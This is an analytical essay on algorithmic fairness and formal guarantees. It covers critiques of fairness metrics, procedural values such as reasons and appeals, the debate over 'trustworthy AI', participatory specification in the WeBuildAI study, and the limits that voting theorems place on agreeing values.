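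Narayanan accepts that such figures are useful diagnostics that can alert people to discrimination, but thinks engineers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy, which is how Seldonian algorithms use them. The lending example, in which a rule of equal approval rates lowered a group's credit scores, supports his warning. But people can easily ignore a diagnostic that has no consequences, and Amsterdam stopped its pilot partly because it had committed to a bias check.

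Narayanan also complains that bias audits don't check whether a tool works. Software that rejects half of all applicants at random gives every group about the same selection and error rates, so it would pass most audits. He knows of no company selling hiring software that has let outsiders test whether its scores predict how well people do the job. When journalists tested Retorio, a tool that rates candidates from video, it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face.

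This is a good objection to current audits, but not to guarantees, because a specification can require evidence that the scores predict performance. It is harder to answer the related complaint that the indignity of performing for a machine falls mainly on poorer people. Employers use these tools mostly to hire for low-paid work in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the engineers who build them. Fairness criteria don't measure this disparity, because each one is applied to a single system.

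Narayanan's last criticism is that technical language hides political choices. In 2016 Amazon chose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery based, it said, on cost and efficiency. An investigation found that Black residents' chance of living in an eligible neighbourhood was less than half that of white residents. A mathematician can write a formula that permits this gap or one that forbids it. Choosing between them means deciding how much a company owes people for injustices it did not commit, and Narayanan thinks the public, not scholars, should decide that. He cites a 2017 warning that many fairness methods might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people noticed. The Justice Department's attack on the four-fifths rule, which it said pushed employers to hire by race, fits that prediction.

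### Five traps

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, had already called it a category error to treat fairness as a property of technology apart from its social setting. They describe five traps for engineers:

- **Framing:** engineers model the software but leave out the people who turn its output into a decision.
- **Portability:** they reuse a tool in a setting where its assumptions no longer hold.
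- **Formalism:** they take a formula for the full meaning of a concept such as fairness, which also depends on procedure and context and stays open to dispute.
- **Ripple effect:** they overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it.
- **Solutionism:** they never ask whether the best answer might involve no technology.

The framing trap can directly undermine a guarantee. Suppose a court's tool provably recommends detention for 30% of each of two groups. If judges overrule a third of those recommendations for one group and a tenth for the other, they detain 20% of the first group and 27% of the second. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover the actual detention rates, which are what defendants care about.

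Something like this happened in Kentucky, according to a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson that Narayanan quotes. After the state introduced a risk assessment tool, white defendants benefited more than Black ones because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in mixed urban areas. Within any one county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups, so checking the tool or even a single courthouse would not have revealed the gap.

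Engineers can avoid this trap by defining the system more broadly, as Selbst and colleagues recommend. The court could set a limit on the gap in detention rates and test the judges' final decisions against it. The guarantee would then cover what happens to defendants, but it would no longer hold if the judges began deciding cases differently.

Solutionism has no technical fix, because anyone who writes a specification usually assumes that somebody will build the system. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) notes that some scholars in the humanities call for "ethical refusal", which means asking whether certain technologies should exist at all.

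### Being heard and being given reasons

An employer who fires a woman because of her race breaks the law. Firing her for another reason may be legal, although she loses her job either way. Selbst and colleagues use this kind of comparison to show that legality depends mainly on how somebody reached a decision, while most fairness formulas measure the outcome.

Several values depend on procedure in this way, or on how one party treats another. Suppose a council's software stops a woman's housing benefit. The council owes her the right amount of money, but also an explanation, a chance to reply and a way to appeal. It also needs the authority to make such decisions. Even if the software was right about her, the council would have treated her badly if it told her nothing.

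Parts of each value can go into a specification:

| Value | What a specification can require | What somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | A letter within five days that names the facts behind the decision | Whether those facts justify stopping the benefit |
| Being heard | A chance to send evidence before payments stop | Whether the official considers the evidence seriously |
| Appeal | A ruling within 30 days by someone who did not make the first decision | Whether that person is willing to change it |
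| Legitimacy | A public vote by the elected council to adopt the rules | Whether the people affected had a fair say |

Engineers could prove the middle column for every case, for instance by showing that the software can't stop a payment until the letter has gone out and the time for a reply has passed. Such a proof would be worth having. Narayanan blames the lack of such protections for much of the harm done by systems that accuse people of welfare fraud, often using faulty data. He adds that organisations resist these protections because appeals need staff, and saving on staff was a main reason for buying the software.

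Each item in the right-hand column is hard to specify for a different reason, and good faith is the hardest. An official who rejects every appeal after 30 seconds can still meet the deadline. The council could look for signs of this by having independent reviewers re-examine 100 randomly chosen rejections without seeing the original rulings. If they would have allowed 30 of the appeals, something is probably wrong, although the reviewers might just be more generous. But if the council then required officials to allow 30% of appeals, they could meet the target by granting whichever ones cost least. Good faith concerns why an official decides as she does, and she could satisfy any fixed measure of it without listening to the people who appeal.

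Detailed rules can even prevent good decisions. Narayanan describes a Facebook moderator who found a photo of a Black child with a white family, captioned "a home is not a home without a pet". Her manager would not remove the post, apparently because no rule covered insults made by combining an image with a caption. Officials need some discretion to deal with unforeseen cases, though that discretion also leaves room for prejudice.

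### Can a machine be trustworthy?

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger belonged to the expert group that wrote the European Commission's guidelines, and he attacked their central idea, trustworthy AI, as soon as they appeared. "Machines are not trustworthy; only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)," he wrote in an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He called the idea "conceptual nonsense" and a way to decorate an investment strategy, but he also thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject.

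*Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) traces the objection to a distinction between trust and reliance. On a common philosophical account, trusting a person means counting on her goodwill or her commitment to you, so she can betray you, whereas a shelf that collapses can only disappoint you. On this account, people can rely on software but can't trust it, because it has no goodwill. The philosopher Mark Ryan would therefore replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

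The weak point is the premise that trust always involves goodwill. Other philosophers reply that people trust guide dogs, artificial limbs and institutions. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, list defenders on both sides and note that philosophers disagree so much about trust that some think there are several kinds of it. The definition of trustworthiness in international standards doesn't mention goodwill, so engineers can use the word consistently if they say what they mean by it.

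Two parts of the objection still hold if the definition changes. Freiman warns that calling machines trustworthy encourages people to hold them responsible. If a certified program misses a tumour, the patient can demand an answer from the hospital or the manufacturer, and the program can't answer in their place. Metzinger points out that good, robust technology makes an unethical government more effective, so a proof that a face recognition system rarely makes mistakes would not reassure a protester who fears the police.

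Baltes and colleagues also describe the view that trusting someone requires not checking up on them. If that is right, a guarantee replaces trust instead of creating it. Someone who has checked the proof that lean-zip returns every file intact no longer needs to trust its makers on that point, but still has to trust whoever chose what to prove.

### Justified distrust

Trusting someone means accepting that they could hurt you, and the same error hurts some people much more than others. Suppose a benefits office uses software that pays claimants sooner, which is worth £20 to each, but wrongly stops 1% of payments for a month. A stopped payment would cost a claimant with savings the equivalent of £500, so her expected loss is £5. It might cost a claimant who would lose her home £10,000, an expected loss of £100. The first claimant has reason to welcome the software and the second has reason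 to oppose it, even if both fully understand the error rate.

Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance* that distrust of AI can be reasonable and healthy. They say the experts who define trustworthiness see AI's benefits clearly but know its harms mostly in the abstract, while marginalised people may know the harms from experience. One example is SyRI, a Dutch system that searched government databases for signs of benefit fraud and targeted deprived neighbourhoods. Marginalised people may also have good reason to distrust the institution that uses the software, and reducing the software's bias would not change that.

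Knowles and colleagues want developers to answer to the people a system could harm, to be open about what they don't yet understand, and to give the public real opportunities to reject a system. They call their account speculative, and they did not measure how common such distrust is or what causes it. But the argument about unequal stakes doesn't depend on those measurements. It implies that a single failure rate can be reasonable for the average person but unreasonable for the people most exposed to failure, so whoever sets the rate should assess the harm to them separately.

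They also object to any algorithm that sorts people into deserving and undeserving. The objection is persuasive for welfare fraud scores but less so for kidney allocation. There aren't enough kidneys, so somebody has to decide who gets them, and deciding by medical need doesn't require a judgement about what people deserve.

### Certification theatre

*Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI* (Salehi Fathabadi, 2026) uses the term "certification theatre" for systems that satisfy formal requirements but ignore what people want to understand, control or hold somebody accountable for. Cryptographers have had a similar argument. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, which sells verified cryptography, and links to a paper titled *Verification Theatre*. Cryspen published a long reply on the strengths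 and limits of formal verification. Symbolic Software is a party to this dispute. Bugs in a library do not show that any proof was wrong, since they may be in code the proofs never covered, so the question, as with VIPER, is what buyers thought they were getting.

Salehi Fathabadi's remedy is participatory verification, in which the people affected help to decide what engineers prove:

1. They say in workshops which values matter to them and negotiate the trade-offs.
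2. Engineers translate the values into constraints, and the participants check the translation.
3. Engineers verify that the model of the system respects the constraints.
4. They explain to the participants what they proved, under which assumptions and with how much confidence.

The second step addresses a real weakness, since translations into logic often lose the original meaning. Her example, a system that coordinates self-driving cars, shows how much work remains. One of its formulas requires every routing decision to have an explanation for which *comprehensible*, *supports* and *overridable* are all true. A tool can check from the program whether a passenger can override a decision, but it can't check whether an explanation is comprehensible until somebody defines the word, perhaps as "nine out of ten passengers can answer a question about it". That definition is a proxy for comprehension,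 with the usual problems of construct validity.

Another formula divides responsibility for each outcome among the parties, in shares that add up to 1. If two companies contributed equally to a crash, each gets 0.5, and if five did, each gets 0.2. But a court might hold each company liable for the full damage, and a manufacturer should not be able to reduce its responsibility by hiring more contractors. Participants might well object to this rule if engineers showed them such a case. Salehi Fathabadi presents the whole example as an illustration and has not yet implemented or tested the method.

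### The case for formalising values

Employers and courts will usually compare formal methods with unaided human judgement, rather than with justice, as the critics do. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* how hard it is to prove that a person has discriminated. A manager who rejects a Black applicant can give a plausible reason and may believe it herself, and nobody can rerun her decision with a white applicant. But an investigator can rerun a model on 10,000 old applications, changing one fact at a time, and examine the data and the goal that its makers chose. This can provide far better evidence than a manager's memory, even if the model's inner workings are unreadable.

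Kleinberg and colleagues add that these benefits depend on suitable legal requirements. Investigators need the records and the right to see them. New York's hiring law lets employers decide whether it applies to them, so the evidence can easily stay hidden.

*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) accepts many of the criticisms but finds four uses for computing, even for people who want fundamental reform. Computing can diagnose a problem by measuring it. It can also formalise the problem, which forces people to define it and can change how they understand it. It can rebut false promises, such as a company's claim that its risk scores meet every fairness criterion, which the impossibility theorems contradict. And it can serve as a synecdoche, a part that stands for the whole, when a scandal about software draws attention to a much older injustice. Narayanan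 agrees that algorithmic bias brought new attention to inequality, and he credits public pressure over fairness with changes such as Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener that was biased against women.

Formalisation can also challenge a practice more deeply than a demand for equal error rates does. Narayanan describes a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a given crime and spending a given time in jail. People considered even short periods in jail so bad that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. The survey assigned a number to the value of liberty, which many people would find crude, but it also provided an argument against detaining people on the basis of any current risk score, even one with equal error rates.

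*Distrust of Artificial Intelligence* (Dwork and Minow, 2022) divides the work between computer science and law. A computer scientist can prove that a model resulted from applying a particular learning method to particular data, but not that its prediction about a new person is correct. When a model predicts whether a student will graduate within four years, the outcome is still undecided, and it isn't even clear what a "70% chance" means for an event that happens once. Law and regulation can give independent experts access, impose duties that go beyond a company's own interests, and provide ways to correct mistakes. People once feared X-rays, which gained wide trust after regulation, professional training and safety standards were introduced.

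Dwork and Minow think spending on appeals and corrections should match the risk of error. They say designers who can't afford this for a system with millions of users "are scaling irresponsibly". A specification could apply their principle by limiting the number of decisions a system may make based on how many appeals its staff can hear. If people appeal 2% of decisions and an official can hear 500 appeals a year, each official supports 25,000 decisions a year.

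Perhaps the best reply to the defenders comes from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, whose 1959 essay on "muddling through" Narayanan recommends. Lindblom argued that officials can't rank values in the abstract, because someone who prefers security to freedom in one decision may reverse the order in another, where security means giving up more freedom. He thought people find out what they value by comparing specific policies. If he is right, asking people for weights in advance will produce specifications that they later disown. But they can still start with a draft specification, check what it would do in particular cases, and revise it repeatedly.

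### Letting people write the rules

In a study published in 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried such a method, called WeBuildAI, with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that takes surplus food to organisations that feed people. Sending each donation to the nearest organisation saves volunteers' time, but poorer areas may need the food more. The team worked with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff.

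Participants compared pairs of possible recipients and said which should get a food donation. Software used these choices to build a model of each person's priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rules and choose between these and the software's model, depending on which represented them better. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with a Borda count. With three recipients, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none.

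When applied to past donations, the resulting algorithm sent more food to poorer areas than the charity's staff had, without longer journeys. The participants felt that their models represented them, and the exercise revealed that staff had been deciding inconsistently. The group was small, and a comparison with past records doesn't show whether fewer people went hungry. Still, the method fits Lindblom's account well, because nobody had to say how much fairness mattered relative to distance before seeing a case.

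Participation doesn't always increase trust. Dwork and Minow cite an experiment in which people who could give feedback to an AI system trusted it less, perhaps because they saw more of its mistakes. This loss of trust might be a good result if the system was unreliable. The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* describes audits in which people without technical knowledge look for social and ethical problems early in development. These people may be most useful when they still doubt the system after auditing it.

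A greater danger is that nobody has to act on what participants say. In *Beyond the Facade*, van Geuns calls participation an "empty window display" unless it redistributes power, and wants legal mandates and long-term funding for it. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients could only advise the city to stop, and the city continued for more than a year.

### What voting can settle

Even a panel with real power may be unable to agree on a specification by voting. Suppose a judge, a defendant and a possible victim have to choose a fairness criterion for a risk tool:

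| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Calibration | Equal false positives | Equal false negatives |
| Defendant | Equal false positives | Equal false negatives | Calibration |
| Victim | Equal false negatives | Calibration | Equal false positives |

Two of the panel's three members prefer calibration to equal false positives, two prefer equal false positives to equal false negatives, and two prefer equal false negatives to calibration, so each criterion loses to one of the others. If the panel votes on one pair and then votes between the winner and the remaining criterion, the remaining criterion always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

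In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no clever voting rule avoids every such problem. His theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
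- No single person's ranking always prevails.

The Borda count breaks the second condition. Suppose three of five models in the food charity rank shelter X first, Y second and Z third, while the other two rank Y first, Z second and X third. Y wins with seven points, against six for X and two for Z. If Z closes, X beats Y by three points to two, although every model still ranks X and Y in the same order. A proof that the software counts the points correctly would not rule out this reversal. ARIA's plan to combine people's preferences about specifications will face the same limits.

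The theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone. A rule that also uses how strongly people feel can escape it, provided there is some way to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's. Discussion before the vote may also offer a way around the theorem by bringing people's rankings closer together.

Choosing a threshold is often easier than choosing a criterion. Suppose five people want to tolerate gaps of up to 2, 3, 5, 10 and 15 percentage points, and each likes a threshold less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The middle value, 5, beats every other value in a majority vote, as the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948. Choosing the middle value also gives nobody a reason to exaggerate, since the person who wants 15 can't move the middle by asking for 50.

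The result still depends on who votes. If two representatives of the software company join the panel and both want 15, the middle value rises from 5 to 10.
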